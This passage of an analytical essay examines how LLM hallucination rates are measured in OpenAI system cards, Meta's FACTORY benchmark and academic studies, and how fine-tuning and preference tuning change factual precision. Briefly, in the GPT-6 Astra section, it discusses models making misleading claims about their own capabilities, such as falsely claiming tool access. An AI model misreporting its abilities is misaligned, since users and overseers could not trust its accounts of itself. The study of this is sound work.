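GPT-5's share of wrong claims was 26% lower than GPT-4o's (9.6% vs 12.9%), and its share of answers with a major error was 44% lower (11.6% vs 20.6%). These two measures are easy to mix up. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* said that GPT-5's hallucination rate was 26% smaller than GPT-4o's, but gave the rates for answers, "11.6% vs 20.6%".

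OpenAI validated the grader by having people judge the claims it had extracted, and the two agreed 75% of the time. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader had tended to identify more real errors than the people had. The sample probably contained many more suspected errors than a random sample would. If the grader flagged at most 13% of claims and people flagged fewer, they could disagree on 25% only if they almost never flagged the same claim. This makes it hard to turn the agreement rate into a margin of error for the 4.5%.

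### Tests on conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) covers GPT-5.2. OpenAI again used production prompts and both units, and described GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors. In its cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a different test, based on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors.

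GPT-5.5's result shows why it matters whether factuality is measured per claim or per answer. OpenAI reported that its claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. A 23% rise is possible only if fewer than 82% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, so OpenAI may have meant that errors fell by 23%. If a model makes ten claims per answer and each independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 65% of its answers contain an error. If its successor gets only 7.7% of claims wrong but makes twelve or thirteen per answer, that figure falls to about 63%. The change helps a reader who wants many facts much more than one who wants an answer free of errors.

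OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat the error that the user had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures, the share of answers with any error and the share that repeat the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when set to reason little before answering. The company warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in production.

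Choosing conversations this way can also favour the newer model. If users flagged a conversation because an older model got a fact wrong, that model is likely to get it wrong again. A new model that was no more accurate overall, but made different mistakes, would score higher on the set. The size of this effect depends on how many of the flags came from the older model being compared. A fresh sample of ordinary conversations would avoid the problem.

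### The 4.2% figure for GPT-6 Astra

The most widely repeated figure for Astra comes from a different test, an "internal hallucination benchmark" listed in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. The Next Web (2026) reported this as a fall in Astra's hallucination rate, without saying what the benchmark measured.

The benchmark may not measure factual claims about the world. The table lists it under alignment, next to tests of whether the model stays within its authorised limits. The announcement also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, and reports that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make them in one evaluation. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, which is close to that figure, so the benchmark probably counts statements such as a false claim to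 have access to a tool, which an encyclopaedia could not confirm or refute.

Readers can't easily check this. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), in Fortune, quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Forlini also found that the published figures changed on launch day, from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for Sol, and returned to their original values by the next day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That is a reasonable explanation, but a few points is as large as Astra's whole score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common and that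 companies should report what changed when they revise a score. The missing details seem a more serious problem than the changes, because without a definition and a sample size nobody can tell what a drop from 12.2% to 4.2% means.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, gives Astra a "hallucination rate" of 51%, down from 92% for Sol. This doesn't contradict OpenAI, because the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only factual questions it fails to answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 20% of all questions, 25% of the questions it attempted, or 50% by Artificial Analysis's definition. Astra's accuracy rose by only four points, so most of its improvement must have come from declining more often. OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives gpt-5-thinking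 a hallucination rate of 40% without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, apparently as a share of all questions.

### Meta's human-verified questions

In *FACTORY*, published a week before the GPT-5 card, Chen, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) reported much worse results for leading models. They argued that the usual prompts had become too easy and that many were faulty. For example, one LongFact question is about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494.

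To build a better set, the researchers used Wikipedia titles to retrieve documents and had Llama models write questions from them. The models answered the questions, a version of VeriScore checked the answers, and the researchers kept the questions on which the models' factual precision was below 60%. Then 39 people revised or rejected questions so that each remaining question called for facts, made sense on its own, and had an answer that was available in trustworthy public sources and wouldn't change by the next year. This left 10,156 questions. One question is about the difficulties Benni McCarthy met in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC, and how the team did in league and cup. A hard subset contains the 421 questions on which some GPT and Claude models had a precision of about 50%.

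Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered each question using 20 retrieved passages. For each model and question set, people took 100 random sentences, corrected the extracted claims where necessary, and searched the web for evidence. Precision was above 90% for most models on LongFact, about 85% on the hard part of FactBench, about 75% on Meta's full set and about 60% on its hard part. Answers were about equally long on all the sets, so length doesn't explain the drop.

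About 40% of claims on the hard part therefore had no support that people could find online. The figure is high partly because the researchers chose questions that similar models had answered badly. Some of the unsupported claims may also be true but undocumented, which is more likely for claims about a South African football coach than for claims about the International Monetary Fund. All six models are now old, so the 40% isn't an estimate for current models. It does show that a model can score above 90% on a popular test and still be unreliable on obscure, detailed questions.

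Chen and colleagues also split 100 of the hard questions into simpler ones about each person or thing mentioned. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this time without retrieval, scored higher on these than on the hard questions but lower than on the older tests. Both models lacked some of the basic facts, and having to combine facts made the original questions harder still.

### Why the published rates differ so much

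OpenAI and Meta both tested GPT-4o on LongFact, so the questions alone can't explain the gap between 1% and 40%. OpenAI found that about 1% of GPT-4o's claims were wrong without browsing. Meta found that around 10% of leading models' claims were wrong on LongFact, even with retrieved passages, and that this rose to 40% on Meta's hard questions. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different versions of GPT-4o and different samples of LongFact, but it suggests that the testing method matters at least as much as the questions.

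One difference is that Meta instructed the models to include as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, and each added detail is another chance to be wrong. The way claims are extracted also affects the scores, as with FActScore's decomposers. OpenAI's grader listed only claims relevant to the prompt, while Meta's annotators worked through random sentences.

Browsing had its largest effect on biographies, where it cut o3's error rate from 24.2% to 5.7%. On LongFact's concepts it made little difference, and o4-mini did slightly worse with it. Browsing also makes the grader less independent of the model, because both may find the same web page. If that page is wrong, the grader will pass the model's mistake, which raises $r$ in the correction formula.

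The grader's rule for uncertain claims may matter most. Meta's figure for unsupported claims includes those for which people found no evidence either way. OpenAI's grader could mark such claims "unsure", and a rate based only on claims marked "false" would leave them out. The grading prompt in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) is more lenient still, instructing a model to mark a claim as true if it is partly true, extremely vague or impossible to verify. This rule suits the paper's purpose of collecting definitely false claims, but it would make a vague model look very accurate.

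When error rates are near 1%, even a good grader's mistakes matter. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 0.5% of correct claims and misses a third of the wrong ones. A measured error rate of 1.0% would then correspond to a true rate of about 0.8%, and a measured 5.7% to about 7.9%. The worse model's true error rate would be about ten times the better model's, compared with about six times in the measured rates.

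A company's figures for the same model can change from one report to the next. According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI's charts in the GPT-5.2 card gave GPT-5 Thinking an error rate of 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers. The August figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. If Aigazine copied the numbers correctly, the claim error rate fell by about three quarters while the answer error rate rose by about half, which suggests that the test changed more than the model did. In the Astra card, OpenAI cautions that safety scores from different cards are generally not comparable because its graders, datasets and policies change.

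The same problem rules out comparisons with 2023 FActScores. ChatGPT scored 58.3% then, so about 42% of its claims failed, while gpt-5-thinking with browsing got 1.0% wrong on the same kind of prompt. But the 2023 fact-checkers used only English Wikipedia and counted claims against the model if they were irrelevant or not found there. OpenAI's grader searched the web and left irrelevant claims out, and gpt-5-thinking could look up the answers.

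Such choices can change a score substantially, as GPT-4o's biographies show. OpenAI found 5.6% of their claims wrong, BAFE found 5% to 10%, and Bouchard and colleagues found 21%, each with their own list of people and their own grader. Someone could measure progress since 2023 by grading old and new biographies the same way, since Min and colleagues released ChatGPT's biographies and OpenAI published its grading prompts.

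## What tuning for helpful answers does to factuality

A finished model's score doesn't show which stage of training made it more or less accurate, so researchers compare a model before and after a single stage. Preference tuning seems the most likely stage to reduce accuracy, since developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful rather than which is truer.

Researchers have proposed three ways in which tuning for helpfulness could lower accuracy. Raters may reward length and detail, so that a tuned model makes more claims, and the extra ones are about things it learned less well. Raters may reward confidence they can't check, so that the model hedges less and declines to answer less often, even if its answers don't get longer. Or the training answers may contain facts the model never learned, which could train it to state things it hasn't learned. This third problem can also arise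 in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before preference tuning begins.

### Length and detail

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) put Meta's Llama-2 70B through both stages. For SFT, they used 3,200 instructions, each with its best-ranked human answer, from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations. For DPO, the resulting model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 further instructions and graded them itself from 1 to 5. The researchers paired the best- and worst-graded answers to each instruction and dropped ties, which left 18,454 pairs.

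No human raters took part in the DPO stage. The grading prompt awards points for relevance, coverage of the question, usefulness and expert knowledge, but none specifically for accuracy. The experiment is therefore a good test of what happens when answers are graded only for helpfulness, but weaker evidence about human raters, who might notice some of the errors.

A GPT-4 judge preferred the tuned model's answers to the SFT model's 72.9% of the time on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following that is the usual measure of helpfulness. Lin and colleagues also counted correct and wrong claims on three sets of prompts: biographies of the 183 people from Min and colleagues' study, 241 factual instructions from AlpacaEval ("Alpaca Fact"), and 141 knowledge-heavy instructions from FAVA. Tuning had made the biographies 22% longer and answers on the other two sets more than 60% longer.

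| Prompts | Correct / wrong claims before DPO | After DPO | Accuracy of the added claims | FActScore | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 / 26.8 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 30% | 44.7% → 42.3% | 44% → 41% |
| Alpaca Fact | 16.7 / 29.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 53% | 38.6% → 41.6% | 37% → 40% |
| FAVA | 21.2 / 25.8 | 28.1 / 26.8 | 87% | 54.4% → 52.9% | 45% → 51% |

The claim counts and FActScores come from the paper, and the other two columns follow from the counts. The average biography gained 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones, so about 30% of the net addition was correct. (DPO changes whole answers instead of appending to them, so "added" here means only the difference in the totals.)

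The number of wrong claims rose on all three sets, which Lin and colleagues emphasize. But longer answers nearly always contain more errors, while precision fell on biographies and rose on Alpaca Fact. On FAVA, FActScore, which averages precision over answers, fell by 1.5 points, while precision pooled over all claims rose by six. The tuned model probably did better on instructions that drew many claims and worse on some that drew few.

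The same answers can also be scored by subtracting the number of wrong claims from the number of correct ones. By this measure, DPO lowered the average score for biographies from −5.7 to −10.4, barely changed it for Alpaca Fact answers (−12.3 to −11.7), and raised it for FAVA answers from −4.6 to +1.3. The experiment therefore supports the length explanation for biographies, but hardly at all for FAVA, where nearly all the claims the model added were correct.

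Biographies are a hard case because many of the people on Min and colleagues' list are obscure. For Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the tuned model wrote a detailed biography full of mistakes, whereas the SFT model wrote a fairly short one. For the South Korean actor Ji Sung, all the models gave detailed and mostly correct accounts. These are single examples, but they fit the table. Extra detail makes a biography less accurate when the model has already used the facts it learned about the person.

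DPO trains a model toward whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the others, so it can make answers shorter as well as longer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes preference pairs built from factuality scores, in which the better answers tended to be shorter. Training on these pairs with DPO produced a model whose answers were much shorter.

### Confidence that raters can't check

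The early evidence on confidence comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Crowdworkers marked 900 texts (summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating more than any other error, and that factual errors lowered it much less.

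In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models answer either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. They carefully annotated 300 outputs to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive texts. Crowdworkers also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and claimed less.

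Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of the effect is unclear, since good answers may simply seem more assertive. They also cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

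The findings so far concern raters, and Hosking and colleagues had only one comparison to show the effect on a trained model. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta tuned with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B in answers of equal rated quality. The two models differ in size, maker and training data, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

Later writers have mostly assumed that the effect exists. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists biases towards fluent wrong answers and towards long answers among the common errors in preference data. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example that illustrates the mechanism but does not measure it. When the question is Australia's capital, a rater prefers a confident sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most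 iconic city", to the bare answer "Canberra".

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) measures overconfidence in small models trained on mathematics problems. Of the reward schemes compared, the one that rewarded only correct answers left the models most overconfident. This scheme did not use human preferences. It also did not penalize confident mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive in benchmarks. Human raters may therefore not be the cause of overconfidence in a tuned chatbot.

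### Facts the model never learned

In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on more accurate biographies, and the biographies it wrote became less accurate. The pre-trained model first wrote ten biographies for each of 495 people, once from memory and once with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The researchers then used the two collections for SFT and DPO, and tested each resulting model, without retrieval, on Min and colleagues' 183 people.

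| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Correct / wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Pre-trained, with retrieved passages | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on the retrieval-aided biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FActScore | **41.6%** | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-aided biographies preferred to its own | **23.5%** | 12.7 / 34.9 |

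The retrieval-aided biographies were 16 points more accurate than those written from memory, yet a model trained to prefer them scored 18 points below the model trained on its own ranked answers. Lin and colleagues conclude that training a model on information it doesn't have encourages it to produce unfamiliar details, and that a model should learn from its own answers. *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025) also reports better results from self-generated data for both SFT and DPO.

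The two DPO runs differed in how their pairs were built, as well as in how familiar the facts were. In the run that failed, the preferred biography always came from the retrieval-aided model. The loss could therefore fall if the trained model exaggerated whatever distinguishes such texts, perhaps a higher density of names and dates, without learning any facts. The claim counts suggest that something like this happened, since both sources of training text averaged about 35 claims per biography and the trained model averaged 48. In the successful run, both biographies in every pair came from the same model, so there was no such difference to exaggerate. The pilot is strong evidence against this way of building pairs, but weaker evidence that unfamiliar facts were the only cause of the failure. With SFT, which only trains the model to imitate, the retrieval-aided biographies lowered the score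 by only about two points.

Short questions allow a cleaner test, because it's easier to tell whether a model knows a single answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question many times before any fine-tuning, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

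The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the harm came only once they had learned them. Across all the runs, test accuracy (in percent) was close to

$$36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the copy had learned, as shares of the whole dataset. A copy trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% if training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes over the data, and 25.8% after 50 passes. A copy trained on the natural mixture scored 43.5% and 41.8%. Most strikingly, on questions that PaLM had consistently answered correctly before fine-tuning, the copy trained on unknown facts got 95.6% right at the early stop and 55.8% at the end.

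Stopping training early made the unknown examples almost harmless, which makes it harder to apply the result to chatbots. The SFT stage in the FLAME paper made only about three passes over the data, judging by its training settings. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and learning rates differ. But if a model learns few new facts in three passes, memorizing them can't be the main reason human-written answers hurt Llama-2's factuality.

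*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation that doesn't require memorization. It found that when a fine-tuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, its wrong answer tends to resemble the answers given to unfamiliar examples in its training. The model makes up a confident, detailed answer if those answers were confident and detailed, and becomes more likely to decline if they were "I don't know". On this account the model learns a style of answering, which it could pick up in a few passes over the training data.

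More recent explanations concern changes inside the model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the damage to forgetting, in which new training interferes with facts the model had already stored. The drop from 95.6% to 55.8% looks a lot like this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related effect, in which a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts. Forgetting and imitation could both contribute, and forgetting may matter more the longer training lasts.

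The most direct test on ordinary chatbot training data is *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, August 2026). It split the human answers in Open Assistant into claims and tested whether the pre-trained Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, already knew each one. For each claim, the team wrote five questions and sampled two of the model's answers to each. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced an answer that confirmed it and no more than two produced one that contradicted it. By this test, the model knew 79% of the claims that called for knowledge, so roughly a fifth were new to it.

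They then trained three versions on the same prompts, each with 1,777 rewritten answers and 302 refusals. The versions differed only in which factual claims stayed in the answers. The table gives results for biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims among those kept | Prompts declined | Supported claims, all answers | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
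| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Removing every unknown claim clearly helped. Compared with the half-and-half version, it reduced unsupported claims by about 62%, but it also reduced supported ones by 37%. The effect isn't proportional to the share of unknown claims, since the half-unknown version did about as badly as the all-unknown one. The same pattern appeared on WildHalu, a second test on 500 varied subjects, where the share of claims supported was 84.7% for the fully known version and about 79% for the other two.

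The refusals are the interesting part. All three versions trained on the same number of refusals, yet only the first learned to decline often. A plausible reason is that refusals teach a model to recognize its ignorance only if the other training answers stay within what it knows. If those answers also contain unknown facts, nothing in the data links ignorance with declining. This fits Kang and colleagues' account well. It also means that much of the rise in precision may come from skipping the hardest people rather than from writing better biographies of the rest. (Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported in their FActScore, unlike Min and colleagues, so the table uses the share among the claims actually made.)

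### FLAME's recipe

Lin and colleagues designed their remedy around these problems. FLAME changes both stages of the 70B experiment:

1. The SFT model sorts the instructions by whether an answer needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. Of the 3,200 in the SFT data, 1,013 did.
2. For these, the pre-trained model's own answers replace the human ones in SFT. It writes ten per instruction after seeing five similar instructions with human answers. The other instructions keep their human answers.
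3. DPO uses the ordinary helpfulness pairs plus 4,211 factuality pairs. To make these, a program scores the answers to each factual instruction claim by claim, using retrieved passages, and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. It discards pairs whose helpfulness grades differ by more than half a point.

Keeping the two kinds of pair separate matters because a single helpfulness grade can hide a factual error, as Hosking and colleagues found with human ratings. The results below show FActScores and how often the AlpacaEval judge preferred each model to the one with ordinary training.

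| SFT | DPO | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% | – |
| FLAME | Ordinary | 46.3% | 43.9% | 55.0% | 50.4% |
| Ordinary | FLAME | 44.9% | 45.0% | 56.4% | 51.7% |
| FLAME | FLAME | **47.9%** | **48.7%** | **58.9%** | 51.2% |
| Ordinary | Factuality pairs only | 47.1% | 48.2% | 57.9% | 40.8% |

The full recipe gained about six points or more on every set with no loss of helpfulness, and its answers contained more correct claims as well as fewer wrong ones. Changing the SFT answers helped more than changing the preferences on biographies but less on the other two sets, as one would expect if unfamiliar facts do the most harm on obscure subjects. Using factuality pairs alone did nearly as well on accuracy, but the judge then preferred the ordinary model about 59% of the time.

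Sorting the instructions was important. Making factuality pairs from all instructions raised the biography score from 45.0% to 46.8% (with ordinary SFT) but lowered the judge's preference from 51.7% to 46.8%. A further filter, meant to skip sentences that need no checking, such as "Of course", made the results worse, probably because the model was bad at recognizing such sentences.

The program that ranked answers for factuality agreed only weakly with human error counts (rank correlation 0.34). It relied on a Llama model much like the one in FActScore's verifier, so part of the gain may reflect that verifier's biases. Even the full FLAME recipe produced less accurate biographies than the pre-trained model, which scored 53.1% when given five examples to imitate. The pre-trained model's biographies contained 29 claims each, compared with 54 for FLAME's.

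The SFT half of the recipe has also failed to replicate on a smaller model. When Becker and colleagues applied it to Qwen 3 4B, 34.0% of claims in biographies were supported, compared with 36.0% after training on human answers. On WildHalu, the figures were 73.0% and 76.6%. A 4-billion-parameter model makes many mistakes, and training on its own unchecked answers teaches it to repeat them. Removing claims that Wikipedia didn't support raised the biography figure to 42.3%. Keeping the human answers and cutting only what the model couldn't recall raised it to 56.2%, though the model then declined half of the biographies. These results support training within a model's knowledge more than they support the assumption that a model knows whatever it writes.

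### Conflicting results for Llama-2-Chat

Lin and colleagues also tested Llama-2-Chat 70B, which Meta made from the same pre-trained model with its own SFT and RLHF. It scored 33.2% on biographies, compared with 44.7% for their SFT model. They took this as a sign that standard training may encourage hallucination even with a commercial developer's data. Tian and colleagues had found the opposite with the 7B version, which scored 74.8% on biographies, compared with 70.1% for their own SFT model.

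| | Lin and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of both models | 70B | 7B |
| People in the test | 183, from obscure to famous | 59, all well known |
| Request | A bio | A short biography |
| SFT model, correct / wrong claims | 21.1 / 26.8 | 12.2 / 5.2 |
| Llama-2-Chat, correct / wrong claims | 23.4 / 43.6 | 19.0 / 6.4 |
| Accuracy of the chat model's extra claims | 12% | 85% |

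In both studies the chat model made 40% to 50% more claims than the SFT model. The studies differ only on whether the extra claims were right. Pooling all claims instead of averaging scores across answers doesn't remove the conflict, since Llama-2-Chat still scores lower than the SFT model in one study and higher in the other.

The rarity of the people is the most convincing explanation, since extra sentences about an obscure person are mostly guesses. The scores also support this explanation. Lin and colleagues' pilot included a 7B model fine-tuned on model-written biographies, much like Tian and colleagues' SFT model. It scored 37.9% on the list with obscure people, 32 points lower than Tian and colleagues' model scored on well-known ones. Part of that gap comes from the grading, because Lin and colleagues used the stricter version of FActScore's verifier, whose added test lowered ChatGPT's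 estimated score by 17 points in 2023. But each study graded both of its models in the same way, so the grader alone is unlikely to have reversed their order.

The SFT models were also quite different. Tian and colleagues trained theirs on biographies written by the older Llama-1 7B, errors included, which makes it a weak baseline. Lin and colleagues trained theirs on the best human answers to a wide range of instructions. Neither group used the model that Meta had just before it began preference tuning, so both comparisons mix the effect of Meta's preference tuning with the effect of its SFT data. Lin and colleagues' conclusion about standard training is stronger than their comparison supports.

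Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference. Before any tuning, Llama-2 scored 39.1% at 7B and 53.1% at 70B on the same people, so size should have favoured the larger chat model, which did badly. That model did write far more, at 67 claims per biography against 25, but the word "short" in Tian and colleagues' prompt could account for much of that gap. Running both chat models on both lists of people would separate these explanations.

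On medical questions, Tian and colleagues found almost no difference in precision between Llama-2-Chat 7B (63.6%) and their SFT model (63.5%). Preference tuning also didn't lengthen the answers in this case. The chat model made fewer claims, 15 per answer compared with 18 or 19.

### The same model before and after preference tuning

Newer studies avoid mismatched baselines by testing the same model before and after preference tuning. Chaduvula and colleagues did this with seven open models, as a baseline for their own method. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer for factuality from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5.

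| Model | Before standard DPO | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| Average | 22.0% | 22.1% |

Chaduvula and colleagues stress that standard DPO often makes factuality worse, and it did in five of the seven models. But the average didn't change, because the two models that hallucinated most before tuning got better. Training on the same preference data may pull models towards a similar level, helping weak ones and harming good ones, but seven models are too few to establish that.

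The "before" models had already received instruction tuning from their developers, so the table measures the effect of one more round of tuning, on a different company's data. The researchers had also rebalanced their dataset and added deliberately falsified answers. If the standard runs used that set, the preferred answer would have been the false one more often than in ordinary preference data. Also, a grade for a whole answer can't show whether a model made worse claims or just more of them.

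OLMo 3 7B is better for seeing the effect of tuning, because its developers published the model after each stage of its official training: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify. Becker and colleagues scored all three checkpoints. The figures for claims per answer, and for FActScore excluding refusals, are calculated from their results.

| Test and checkpoint | Declined, of 500 | Claims per answer | Share supported | FActScore without refusals |
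|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, SFT | 9 | 31 | 30.7% | about 34% |
| Biographies, DPO | 200 | 38 | 45.7% | about 44% |
| Biographies, reinforcement learning | 229 | 35 | 51.8% | about 49% |
| WildHalu, SFT | 7 | 18 | 77.9% | about 75% |
| WildHalu, DPO | 25 | 21 | 76.6% | about 75% |
| WildHalu, reinforcement learning | 29 | 20 | 78.5% | about 77% |

DPO made the answers longer on both tests, as it had in FLAME. On WildHalu, about 65% of the added claims were accurate, below the model's usual 78%, and the share of supported claims fell slightly. Becker and colleagues' own FActScore for this test rises by 0.9 points at the DPO stage, but only because they count refusals as perfect answers.

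These biographies changed in the opposite direction from FLAME's. After DPO, the model declined to describe 40% of the people and made over 4,000 fewer unsupported claims, but about 600 more supported ones. Declining the hardest cases must explain part of the higher precision, but not all of it. Even if all of the SFT model's supported claims had been about the 300 people the DPO model still described, it would have averaged 15.5 supported claims per biography, compared with the DPO model's 17.4.

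This is evidence against the idea that preference tuning inevitably rewards confident guessing. Refusals lowered Hosking and colleagues' ratings more than any other fault, yet OLMo's preference data taught the model to refuse far more often. We can't tell from the comparison which preference pairs caused this, because the developers' data differ from FLAME's in many ways. The length effect appears in both models, but the effect on refusals seems to depend on which answers the developers chose to prefer.

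## Using factuality itself as the preference

If the effect of preference tuning depends on which answers developers prefer, they can try preferring the more accurate ones. Tian and colleagues did this in 2023, using a program instead of people to decide which answer was better.

### From scores to preference pairs

For biographies, the procedure had five steps:

1. Llama-1 7B wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, with enough randomness that they differed.
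2. GPT-3.5 split each biography into atomic claims.
3. A program estimated how likely each claim was to be true, and averaged the estimates to score the biography.
4. For every two biographies of the same person, the program marked the higher-scoring one as preferred and dropped ties.
5. The model in training went through SFT on all the sampled biographies, then DPO on the pairs.

Ten biographies of each person make 45 pairs, so 296 people give at most 13,320 pairs. A second dataset has six questions on each of 150 medical conditions and six answers to each question, which gives at most 13,500 pairs.

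The researchers tried two ways of scoring a claim. One used FActScore's verifier to check the claim against Wikipedia. The other used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned the claim into a question, Llama-1 answered it 20 times, and a program grouped the matching answers. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group. The question had to be specific, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might split the answers between the cello and basketball, and the score would then understate the model's confidence that he plays the cello.

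The Gerwig biography with the invented art school had 13 sound claims out of 19, or 68%. Suppose another of the ten samples read: "Gerwig is an American actress and filmmaker, born in Sacramento in 1983. She studied at Barnard College and directed *Lady Bird*." All seven of its claims are sound, so it scores 100% and becomes the preferred answer. DPO then raises its probability relative to the longer one. The label applies to every difference between the two texts, so training pushes the model away from the longer text's true claims and its length, as well as from the art school and the Tony nomination. Accuracy stands out only across thousands of pairs, because most of the preferred answers share it.

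Suppose that, under self-consistency, 19 of 20 answers give Gerwig's birthplace as Sacramento, and 9 of 20 give her college as Barnard while the rest are scattered among other colleges. The birthplace scores 0.95 and the college 0.45. The paper describes the score as the share of answers in the largest group, whether or not that group agrees with the claim, so the art school would also score 0.45, based on answers that name Barnard. The method therefore gives low scores to claims on subjects the model is unsure about, whether the claims are true or false. It also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

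Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, object that consistency depends on how well a model generates answers, which may not reflect the knowledge stored in it. They instead show the model a claim and use the probability it assigns to "true". Because models were overconfident about their own answers, the researchers first trained the evaluating model on true-or-false examples made from about 82,000 questions with known answers. Tuning on the resulting scores produced biographies with higher FActScores than tuning on consistency scores did. However, some of the known answers come from Wikipedia, so this version still relies partly on a reference.

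### Results on biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues tested the tuned models with prompts about 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training data. The table gives the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer for Llama-2 7B, with factual precision in brackets.

| Llama-2 7B | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 (70.1%) | 11.8 / 6.8 (63.5%) |
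| Tuned on Wikipedia scores | 17.1 / 2.0 (**89.5%**) | 12.5 / 3.5 (**78.3%**) |
| Tuned on self-consistency | 11.3 / 2.1 (84.6%) | 11.4 / 4.8 (70.4%) |

Both kinds of tuning removed about 60% of the wrong claims from biographies. Tuning with Wikipedia scores also increased the number of correct claims by 40%, so the gain in precision didn't come from writing less. Training on biographies of 296 other people can't have taught the model much about the 59 in the test, so it had probably learned most of those facts in pre-training and seldom used them. Tuning with self-consistency reduced the total number of claims by 23% and the number of correct ones slightly.

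Tuning also helped Llama-2-Chat, though less than it helped the model without earlier preference training. Meta had already trained Llama-2-Chat on human preferences. Tuning with Wikipedia-based scores raised its precision from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical questions. Tuning with self-consistency scores gave the weakest result, raising precision on medical questions only to 64.5%.

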